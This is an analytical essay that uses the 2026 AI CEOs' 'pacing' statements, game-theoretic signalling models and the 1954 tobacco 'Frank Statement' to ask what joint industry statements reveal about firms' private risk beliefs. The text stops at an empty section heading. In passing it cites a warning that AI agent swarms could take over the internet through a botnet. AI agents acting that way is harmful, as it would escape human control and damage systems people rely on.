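# What industry coalition statements reveal about firms' private beliefs about risk

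## The question: what a firm believes and what its joint statements can show

Companies whose products carry risks often speak about those risks together. They sign joint letters, make joint promises to governments and pay trade associations to argue for them. A coalition statement is a public text or position that several firms adopt together. The firms choose what it says, but regulators, investors and journalists want clues about how dangerous the firms themselves think the product is. Historians have asked this about cigarette makers and oil companies. More recently, people have asked it about frontier AI companies, because their leaders warn of catastrophe while continuing to develop the technology. These are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general AI models.

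On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their companies are rivals and rarely agree.

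Observers disagreed about whether they meant it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the firms they govern. 虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026; roughly, "Five men in one 'AI doomsday' play"), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gave each chief executive a motive. It said Amodei wanted a safety label that would raise Anthropic's price before it sold shares to the public. Altman was losing money and needed a respectable reason to delay OpenAI's own listing, and Musk was behind in the race and would benefit if it slowed. A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) called such stories "clearly false", partly because Amodei was already debating the danger in 2013, when he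 had no job in technology.

### Whose belief

All of these readers took for granted that a company has a belief to express or hide. Philosophers disagree about what that could mean. The simplest view is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists this view among the "summative" accounts. It fits companies badly. Schwengerer (2022) points out in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that the workers in an Apple store are part of Apple but have no say in what Apple intends or believes. Only its "operative members", the people whose views count when the company decides, have a say.

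Schwengerer defends a rival account, joint acceptance, on which a group believes whatever its operative members agree to let stand as the group's view, even if none of them privately holds it. On this account, a firm's agreed public position can hardly misreport its belief, because the agreement creates the belief. The standard objection is a lightly fictionalised case about the cigarette maker Philip Morris, which appears in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press, 2014) and which Schwengerer credits to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Every director accepts the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer, but because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be the opposite. Most people would call that position a lie, but the company can only be lying if it believes the position is false.

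Schwengerer answers that Philip Morris does not lie in this story, but is at fault either for holding a belief against its own evidence or for refusing to count as evidence the studies its directors know about. That may be right, but an outsider who wants to learn about cigarettes from Philip Morris still needs to know what the directors thought, which the official position does not reveal. A firm's risk belief is therefore best defined as what the people who direct the firm think about how likely its product is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. This definition keeps Schwengerer's operative members but drops the idea that their public agreement determines what the firm believes.

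A firm's leaders can disagree about risk. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's policy adviser Page Hedley showed executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The article also describes an "existential debate" inside the company about how far and how fast to go. When a board or an executive team is split like this, the firm has a range of beliefs about risk, and its public statements may reflect the views of whichever faction drafted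 them.

Safety staff and investors are further from the decision. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such a number. That is a fair objection to the figure as a forecast, but the figure is still good evidence of what Hubinger thinks. It is evidence of Anthropic's belief about risk only to the extent that the directors share his view. Investors influence what directors say, whatever the directors believe. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September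 statements.

Joint statements are also hard to interpret because it is often unclear whose views they express. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. An unofficial copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and 267 of the signers are anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They include Amodei and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned six weeks later because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Meta's AI chief scientist and 61 colleagues also signed, but in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, ABC News).

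The signers' comments reviewed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show how little we can infer about a signer's beliefs from a shared statement. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. A statement written to be acceptable to both men and a thousand others will include only what the most reluctant signer can accept.

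### Four things that "worried" can mean

People arguing about whether a firm is "really worried" often mix up four separate questions: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how much the firm's own restraint would reduce it, and which rules the firm wants. Only likelihood and severity are part of the firm's belief about risk.

How bad someone thinks a harm would be is separate from how likely they think it is. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability for this, while Hubinger gave one for a far larger harm. Two directors could both call themselves very worried when one thinks an expensive disaster is more likely than not and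 the other sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction, and they would want quite different precautions.

A firm may expect its own restraint to do little to reduce the risk, which explains a good deal of what looks like hypocrisy. In an invented example, a director puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks it would fall only to 9.8% if her company stopped alone, because rivals would carry on, but to 4% if everyone slowed down. She can build at full speed and sign a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown without contradicting herself. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone held back. Martin reads the AI companies this way, and so does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So continued building does not prove that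 the warnings are insincere, but a director who wasn't worried and wanted to keep building would give the same explanation.

A firm's preferred rules are even less closely tied to its beliefs about risk. Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. On his account, opposition to a pause that year would not have shown that he saw no danger, because the objection was about timing. A firm may also take a strategic position, supporting a rule it dislikes because it expects something worse otherwise. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety publicly ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen, with Senator Bernie Sanders already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. A company could reason this way whatever it believed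 about risk.

### The evidence that outsiders have

Joint letters are the most visible evidence and usually the vaguest, for the reason the July comments show. Pledges to governments are more specific. Many are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces, but an outsider can at least check later whether the firm kept them. Trade associations argue for positions that their members have negotiated, so a member can benefit from an argument without making it in its own name. Refusals to sign are also evidence. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, noticed that Anthropic was missing from a different open letter of July 2026 that praised the open-source tradition of building on other people's work. Three days later the company published its own position, which stressed misuse of AI and the risk from authoritarian governments.

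Other evidence comes from what companies do when they are not addressing the general public. US lobbying reports list the money spent and the bills at issue, but generally not which side the firm took. Spending shows what a company will give up for safety, if its accounts list safety separately. Companies that sell shares in the United States must describe the dangers to their business, known as risk factors, and can face lawsuits if they leave one out. The threat of lawsuits discourages outright denial, but it also leads lawyers to list every danger they can think of. Internal documents released through leaks or court orders come closest to private belief, because their writers were mostly talking to each other. But the person who leaks or litigates chooses which documents the public sees, and an alarming memo from one engineer may never have reached a director.

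### How far a signature should move an observer

Whatever the evidence, its weight depends on a comparison. How probable would it be if the firm were worried, and how probable if it were not? The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the effect on an observer's opinion:

odds of "worried" after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

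Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a firm's directors are worried. Suppose too that 90% of worried firms would sign a certain letter, and so would 70% of unworried ones, because the letter is good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so a signature moves the odds from 1 to 1.29 and the probability from 50% to about 56%. The observer learns very little from it. If the letter were unattractive to firms that don't believe it, so that only 10% of unworried firms would sign, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%. The same calculation works for a firm that declines to sign.

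| Unworried firms that would sign | Likelihood ratio of a signature | Chance "worried" after signing | Chance "worried" after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.29 | 56% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |

When a letter is easy to sign, a refusal changes an observer's estimate of the firm's private beliefs much more than a signature does, because refusals are rarer and come mostly from unworried firms.

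Several signatures can provide little more evidence than one. Of the four AI leaders of 12 September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all seen Amodei's essay, and each could see how silence would look once the others had spoken. If an unworried executive would have joined in almost as readily as a worried one, the later endorsements have ratios close to 1 and add almost no evidence. In that case, an observer who treated all four leaders as independent witnesses to one shared belief would reach too high a probability, raising 1.29 to the fourth power to get about 2.7, or 73%.

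Cynical readings should be used in the same way. A self-interested motive for a warning makes unworried firms more likely to issue it, which lowers the likelihood ratio but does not show that the speaker is insincere. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, describes humanity as entering a "rite of passage". A writer for Fortune (2026) observed that his remedies also suited Anthropic's brand, but added that this did not make him insincere. He would be likely to write such an essay whether or not he was worried, so it is weak evidence of his belief. His 2013 debate is much stronger evidence, because he had no AI company to promote at the time, but it concerns only one man, whose belief may have weakened since. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.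 If informed people with no shares in an AI company often hold this belief, the starting odds that a chief executive holds it should be higher.

Second-hand reports of what a powerful institution "really" thinks deserve the same test, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. On leaving Anthropic, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but that "I hear the same people express fear" in private, a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and, by Alexander's account, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning, which is strong evidence of what he believes but weaker evidence of what the executives believe. People inside an institution mostly hear from colleagues who resemble them, and those colleagues have reason to sound more sympathetic than they are, because agreeing is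 pleasant and keeps a possible critic friendly. People who repeat the claim may also benefit, because a cause looks more promising to funders and recruits if the powerful already support it in secret. And a researcher at a company whose alignment science lead publicly gives a figure above 10% would meet frightened senior colleagues whatever the board thought.

The weak point here is that the 70% and the 10% are guesses. Nobody knows what share of unworried AI companies would sign a given letter, and nobody can look it up, because most of what their directors write to each other remains private. Such guesses can be tested in older industries. Lawsuits and archival research have revealed what tobacco and oil companies knew while their joint statements were still in circulation, so a reader can compare the public text with the private memos. In other industries, records of accidents or emissions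 at least show whether firms kept their joint promises. The companies with open archives are a skewed sample, though. Many of those archives opened because someone sued, and people sue firms they suspect of hiding something, so a count of such cases will make concealment look more common than it is.

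## When words, costs and silence reveal a belief

Whether an unworried firm would sign a letter depends on what it would lose by signing and what it would gain by looking worried. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled situations like this, in which one party knows something, has a reason to distort it, and faces listeners who understand that reason. These models leave out a lot, since they represent a firm as a single person and its risk usually as a single number. But they are a good guide to which facts to check before treating a letter, a purchase or a silence as evidence of what a firm believes.

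### Talk that costs nothing

Most joint letters are cheap talk. They cost nothing to send and bind nobody, and nobody can check them at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still inform listeners when the sender has something to gain. In its model, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that matters to both. If their interests are close enough, the sender can convey which of several intervals the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

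To see why, suppose the sender is a firm and the receiver is a regulator. The true risk is a number from 0 to 1, and the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, so it wants a strictness of 0.60 for a risk of 0.60. The firm wants rules looser than that by a fixed amount, its bias b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

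Exact reports cannot last in this situation. Suppose b is 0.05 and the regulator takes reports at face value. A firm with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. The regulator would learn to add the 0.05 back, the firm would shade its report further, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Coarse reports avoid this because the next lower report would imply a much lower risk, and the firm wants only slightly looser rules.

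The size of the intervals follows from a short calculation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, does it for a sender with the opposite bias, who wants a response b higher than the receiver would choose. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, which is the best guess available. A sender whose truth lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. Writing that out and simplifying gives:

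next boundary = 2 × this boundary − the boundary before + 4b

With b = 1/20, the last term is 0.2. The scale starts at 0, so if the first boundary is x, the next is 2x + 0.2 and the one after is 3x + 0.6. With three intervals, the third boundary is the end of the scale, so 3x + 0.6 = 1, and the interior boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so this sender can use at most three. With two intervals, 2x + 4b = 1, and x falls to 0 when b reaches 1/4. The sender can convey no information when b is 1/4 or more.

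For a firm that wants the risk to look smaller, these boundaries are mirrored, at 0.53 and 0.87. Dean (2017) reaches the same figures in *Cheap Talk* for a sender who wants a lower response.

| Firm's message | True risk | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The firm with a risk of 0.60 wants rules set at 0.55. Saying "medium" gets it 0.70, which misses by 0.15, while saying "low" gets it 0.27, which misses by 0.28, so it truthfully says "medium". Because "low" covers more than half the scale and "high" only about an eighth, a regulator learns little when a firm that wants to look safe reports low risk and a good deal when it reports high risk. At a bias of 1/5, the only boundary is at 0.90, so the firm can credibly say only whether the risk is in the top tenth.

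The direction of the bias therefore changes what a warning means. Critics of the AI companies think alarming statements help the companies by making their products sound powerful or by inviting rules that hurt smaller rivals. If so, the companies' bias runs upwards, the boundaries fall at 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" becomes the vague message, covering everything above 0.47. The same warning would be far more precise coming from a company that loses customers by frightening them. An observer has to work out which way the bias runs before interpreting the wording, and people still disagree about that for AI companies.

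The three intervals are also a best case. Another equilibrium, called babbling, always exists, in which the sender's words have no connection to the truth and the receiver ignores them. Neither gains by being the first to speak carefully or to listen. Wolitzky describes one argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium instead. A sender who is biased upwards should be able to admit credibly to the lowest possible value, since nobody with that bias would invent it. Under some further conditions, this rules out every less informative equilibrium. By the same argument, a regulator should believe a firm that wants to look safe when it admits to the highest possible risk.

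Some companies want the same thing whatever the truth, such as no rules at all. Such a company can't credibly say how large a single risk is, but it may still be believable about which of two risks is worse. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, but can honestly say which good is better because either answer helps the seller equally. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, people could perhaps trust an AI company that always wants to look safe to say whether its models pose more danger in biology or in hacking. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust. If the company cared even slightly which danger people paid attention to, that preference could drive its answer.

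### Several listeners and several speakers

Companies usually speak to more than one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) considers a firm that wants bond-raters to give it a high rating and its union to make low wage demands. Neither would believe the firm in private. In public, its incentive to sound rich to the raters offsets its incentive to sound poor to the union, so it can do best by telling the truth.

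An AI company might likewise want investors to think its product is powerful, and therefore dangerous, but want regulators to think it is harmless. The hypothetical figures below show what the company gains when each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| Truth about the product | From investors | From regulators | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tame | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |

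If only investors were listening, a company with a tame product would call it dangerous, because telling the truth would lose it 2. Investors would therefore have no reason to believe any company. Regulators listening alone would have the same problem, because a company with a dangerous product would call it tame. When both listen, a company gains 2 by being honest, whichever kind of product it has. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works here only because looking powerful is worth more to a company whose product is powerful (5) than to one whose product is not (2), perhaps because a tame product would soon disappoint investors. If the value of each audience's good opinion didn't depend on the truth, every company would make the claim that pleased the audience whose opinion was worth more.

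Even then, the company may prefer to say nothing. If investors assume by default that the product is powerful and regulators assume that it is tame, the company gets 5 from silence when the product is dangerous and 4 when it is tame, compared with 2 from honesty either way. Farrell and Gibbons therefore suggest that such a speaker might refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private.

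An extra audience can also destroy an honest relationship, an effect called subversion. Suppose a company would gain 3 by telling its insurer the truth, whatever the truth is, but would lose 5 if regulators learned that its product was dangerous. With regulators listening, admitting the danger would leave the company 2 worse off, so the insurer learns nothing useful either. Many companies face customers, investors and regulators who would all punish bad news. The incentives to hide it add up instead of cancelling, and each new listener makes a public admission less likely.

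*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker who can consult two informed experts who speak in turn. Hearing both always helps if the experts lean opposite ways, but if they lean the same way, the decision-maker does no better than by hearing the less biased one alone. Marco Battaglini's 2002 work, as Wolitzky presents it, shows that when a question has more than one dimension, two experts whose biases point in different directions can together reveal everything, because each can report on the aspect of the question in which it has no stake. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi later showed that full revelation can fail when only some combinations of facts are possible.

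A regulator can learn more from agreement between AI companies if they have opposing interests in how dangerous AI looks. Companies that compete fiercely for customers may still share the same interest. If a public scare would bring strict rules on all of them, they all have reason to make AI look less dangerous, and a regulator who has heard the least biased company learns nothing from the others. Comparing a company's statements with those of its insurer or a campaign group would be more useful. A joint letter removes even the comparison between companies, because the regulator sees one agreed text instead of several separate ones.

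### Acts that cost something

A costly signal is an act or promise worth making only for a sender who has the belief or intention it conveys. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can identify the able ones even if it teaches them nothing useful.

For a company and its risk belief, let c be the cost of some precaution, such as delaying a product for extra tests. Let v be what the precaution is worth to the company for its own sake, because it makes harm less likely. This is v_L for an unworried company and v_H, which is larger, for a worried one. Let B be what the company gains by looking worried, such as goodwill from regulators. A company that takes the precaution, and convinces observers by doing so, gets v + B − c. One that doesn't gets 0. The worried company acts if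 v_H + B is more than c, and the unworried company holds back if v_L + B is less than c. Only worried companies act, then, when

v_L + B < c < v_H + B

If v_L = 1, v_H = 6 and B = 3, the act separates worried companies from unworried ones when its cost is between 4 and 9. At a cost of 6, a worried company gains 3 by acting and an unworried one would lose 2. At a cost of 3, an unworried company would gain 1 by copying, so both kinds of company act and observers can't tell them apart, which is called pooling. At a cost of 10, neither company acts, and an observer who took inaction for complacency would be wrong about the worried one.

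The size of B matters as much as the cost.

| Gain from looking worried (B) | Costs at which only worried companies act |
|---|---|
| −2: looking worried does harm | Anything below 4 |
| 0: nobody is watching | 1 to 6 |
| 3: looking worried helps | 4 to 9 |
| 6: looking worried helps a great deal | 7 to 12 |

A precaution doesn't show that a company believes in a risk if the publicity is worth as much as the precaution costs. The same precaution can distinguish companies that believe in the risk from those that don't if they expected nobody to find out, which is one reason to value internal records that surface years later. When looking worried hurts a company's reputation, even a statement that costs nothing to make can be informative, because the company accepts that damage by making it. Much of the argument about whether AI leaders mean their warnings is about how much their companies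 gain from looking worried. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies that they gain a lot. The fall in AI stocks after the September statements suggests that looking worried hurts them, though goodwill from governments might outweigh the loss.

Safety work also has commercial value. Customers want products that behave predictably, so an unworried company may still pay for a good deal of it. If the precaution were worth 5 to that company instead of 1, the range of costs that separates worried from unworried companies would shrink from 4–9 to 8–9. Observers would have to identify spending beyond what good business requires, which is hard to do from outside.

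Costs also differ in when they fall and whether the sender can avoid them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state's leaders can show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands by committing publicly, so that backing down would embarrass them at home, or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that sunk costs fall immediately and regardless of what the sender does next, while the cost of tied hands falls later and only on those who back down. Changing only the timing, or only whether the cost depends on backing down, gives two more types. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI.

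| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

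CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its promise. This definition fits tied hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well, because money spent on a testing laboratory is gone whether or not the company later listens to the testers. CSET was also mainly interested in how governments and companies reveal their intentions, and a company's intentions don't necessarily reveal its beliefs about risk. For example, it may intend to test its models carefully for the sake of its customers.

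Most voluntary commitments by companies tie hands, if they do anything. How much a company expects to lose by breaking one depends on the chance that someone notices. Suppose the unworried company from the earlier example, with B = 3, would lose 20 if it were caught breaking a pledge. If outsiders would catch one breach in ten, its expected loss is 2, so it gains 1 by signing and breaking its word. If they would catch half, its expected loss is 10, and it does better not to sign. A vague pledge is close to cheap talk because nobody can show that a company has broken it.

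Instalment costs are harder to fake, but a firm can more easily stop paying them. Anthropic once held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the income it gave up while waiting would be an instalment cost. During such a delay, observers can see the cost so far but have to guess whether the company will keep paying. Quek points out that a sender may also need to tie its hands so that others believe it will pay the remaining instalments.

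Reducible costs are the least familiar type. Quek's example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing takes effort, but that effort is useful if the person leaves. Similarly, a company might hire a large testing staff before supporting a law that requires one. The law would then cost the company less, which makes its support more believable, but the law would also burden any rival without such a staff.

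In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by spending money up front or by tying their hands, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when one act does both, as mobilisation does by costing money immediately and improving the odds in a war. Corporate acts often combine the two as well. A company that announces a new safety institute spends money and stakes its reputation, so the announcement could be a bluff.

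Audiences seem to understand part of this without knowing the theory. Quek told 1,707 American adults about an invented country that threatened war over territory, and varied the type and size of the cost it had accepted in making the threat. Sunk costs, instalments and tied hands made the threat more credible only at the maximum cost, 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and had no effect at 2. Reducible costs helped even at 2. Because the country was invented, the experiment could measure what participants believed but not whether they were right. Still, ignoring small costs is consistent with the separating condition, since an unworried sender could bear them too.

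### What silence gives away

Companies also hold information that they can hide but cannot easily falsify, such as an audited accident record. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of this "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but not lie, from models of cheap talk. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that under verifiable disclosure, withholding information can fail to hide any of it.

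In a simple example, five companies have audited hazard scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where 90 is the most dangerous. The public knows the scores but not which company has which. If all five keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 50, for each. The companies with 10 and 30 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent companies is now 70, so the company with 50 publishes. That raises the average to 80, so the company with 70 publishes too. Only the worst company is still silent, and everyone can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, the public could assume the worst about any company that stayed silent.

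It often fails, and the commonest reason is that outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose each company has only an even chance of having had an audit. Silence might now mean a bad score or no score. The companies with 70 and 90 can hide among those that were never audited, and a careful public would put the average silent company at about 59:

(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.7 ≈ 58.6

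Here 0.5 is the share of companies with no audit and 0.2 is the share with a bad score to hide. The company with a score of 50 still publishes, because 50 is better than the 59 that outsiders would assume if it stayed silent. But the company with a score of 90 can now stay silent and seem average. This also gives companies a reason not to run the audit, or to run it without leaving a record.

Publishing can also harm a company, since it may reveal trade secrets or give documents to people who want to sue. If the harm to each company is equivalent to a loss of 15 points, the company with a score of 70 no longer gains by distinguishing itself from an assumed 80, and unravelling stops one step early. The argument also holds only if the public notices when a company publishes nothing. People who don't notice will go on assuming that its score is average.

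A company can prove that it ran a test, but it cannot prove what its directors believe about the risk. Silence is therefore most revealing about specific things that outsiders know exist, such as a test result that a company has always published before and now leaves out. A missing signature on a joint letter is weaker evidence, because the company may have disliked a sentence, received the text too late, or taken legal advice about acting together with competitors.

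### What changes when companies sign together

A joint statement can be only as strong as its most reluctant signer will accept, as the comments on the July statement showed. Suppose three companies would endorse warnings of strength up to 2, 6 and 9 on a 10-point scale. A letter all three will sign can have a strength of at most 2. From that letter, readers can infer only that each company's limit is at least 2, so they cannot tell the company at 9 from the company at 2. Without the most reluctant company, the other two could sign a letter of strength 6. Organisers who want more signatures therefore have to accept a weaker statement.

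The same logic applies in reverse to joint denials, where the member with the most damaging knowledge or the most cautious lawyers limits how flat the denial can be. Trade associations weaken this limit because their staff write many of the statements, members seldom sign each one, and a member who disagrees can stay quiet without leaving. An association's position is therefore weaker evidence of what any single member believes than a letter that member signed.

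A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it expects to lose much less if they all promise to slow down. In the earlier example, suppose that acting alone costs 6 and acting with everyone else costs 2. An unworried company gains a total of 4 from looking worried and from the precaution itself, so it would refuse to act alone but would gladly sign the joint promise. The joint promise would therefore reveal less about what anyone believes than one company's sacrifice would, even though it might do far more to reduce the danger. In some industries, joint restraint even raises profits, because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. Every company would then want to sign, whatever it thought about the risk.

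A slowdown hurts the leading company most and may help one that is catching up. According to the Chinese commentary, Elon Musk stood to gain from a pause because he was behind. If he was indeed behind, his endorsement is weaker evidence of worry than the leader's would be.

Later signatures add little evidence, as with the endorsements of 12 September. If the first signature has the likelihood ratio of 1.29 from the earlier example, and 95% of worried companies and 94% of unworried ones follow once it is public, each further signature has a ratio of about 1.01. All four together would then raise an observer's estimate only from 50% to 57%.

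Signers can also be sincere and still add little evidence about the danger itself. If four chief executives are worried because they read the same forecast, an observer can correctly conclude that four companies are worried. But all four are relying on one forecast, which could be wrong.

### Why a worried company may keep building

Many people would ignore the statements and look at what companies do. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what someone wants or believes from what they choose and pay for rather than from what they say. If AI companies really feared disaster, the argument goes, they would stop building, so if they continue, they must think the risk is low.

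The argument fails when a company is in a race (the prisoner's dilemma described earlier). Suppose one company's directors put the chance of disaster at 20% if they carry on and 19% if they alone stop, while another company's directors put it at 2% and 1%. They disagree tenfold about the danger of carrying on, but they agree that stopping would reduce it by one percentage point. If both count a disaster as a loss of 1,000, stopping is worth 10 to each. Both will continue if continuing is worth 15 to them, and both will stop if it is worth 5. An outsider can't tell from their actions in either case which company thinks the danger is greater.

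In general, a company continues if

value of continuing > (risk if it continues − risk if it alone stops) × loss from disaster

An outsider who sees a company continue learns only that this inequality holds. Its directors may think the risk is small, or that their own restraint would barely change it. They may also expect enormous benefits from the technology, or care less about other people's losses than their own. A company's choice shows what its directors believe about the total risk only when the company controls that risk. If each company in the example were the sole builder, stopping would remove the danger entirely, which would be worth 200 to the worried directors and 20 to the others. Since continuing is worth 50, only the worried directors would stop.

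Worry can even be a reason to continue. Directors who think they are more careful than their rivals may believe that leaving the race would raise the chance of disaster from, say, 20% to 21%. They would then see stopping as both expensive and harmful, which is also a convenient belief for people who want to build anyway.

A company's attitude to an enforceable agreement should reveal more about its beliefs. Suppose the directors of a worried company believe a general slowdown would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, while those of an unworried company believe it would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. The slowdown is worth 150 to the worried company and 15 to the unworried one. If it costs each of them 30, only the worried company wants it. But the unworried company may still support the agreement publicly. It gains 3 by looking worried and would lose 15 if the agreement came into force, so it benefits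 from supporting the agreement as long as it thinks its support has less than a 20% chance of bringing the agreement about. A company's support for a proposal therefore reveals more when the proposal is closer to taking effect.

Some precautions avoid the race problem because they protect the company regardless of what its rivals do. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 1,000 to the company alone, and a safeguard would halve its likelihood. Directors who put the chance of an accident at 20% would value the safeguard at 100, while directors who put it at 2% would value it at 10. At a price of 30, only the first group would buy it. Similarly, a company that expects trouble will pay more for insurance. Such purchases are useful evidence of what a company believes about lawsuits, break-ins and damage to its own property, but not about the largest harms that AI leaders warn about. A company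 cannot protect itself separately from a disaster that kills everyone, and no insurer would survive to pay a claim.

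## Tobacco: the 1954 "Frank Statement" and the archives that tested it

Lawsuits forced American cigarette makers to open their files. These files contain damning evidence about the companies' later conduct, but they are much less clear about what their leaders believed when they made their first joint statement in 1954.

### The meeting and the advertisement

Two surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, and a 1950 article in a leading American medical journal confirmed it. On 15 December 1953, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, the head of their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, persuaded them that it was better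 to support science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" appeared as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people.

Nine manufacturers and five organisations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners sponsored the statement. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text, in which the sponsors wrote that recent experiments on mice were not conclusive. They attributed four other points to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that lung cancer has many possible causes, that experts disagree about which is to blame, that there is "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes", and that the statistics could equally point to other aspects of modern life.

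The sponsors then stated their own belief about the risk, which joint statements usually leave readers to infer. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," they wrote. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities. They also pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would spend it, with a respected scientist directing the research and a board of outside scientists advising.

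The companies had also agreed not to advertise any brand as safer than the others. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a federal appeals ruling by the D.C. Circuit, quotes a planning memo in which the public relations firm recorded that no manufacturer would advertise its brand as "less likely to cause you-know-what". Until then the companies had competed on such claims. In 1943 Philip Morris had told smokers that its cigarettes were safer, and Lorillard had promoted Old Gold as lowest in nicotine. The agreement removed some of the pressure that such competition puts on companies to disclose what they know, though manufacturers still advertised filters heavily, and smokers could infer that filters reduced the risk.

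### What people wrote in private

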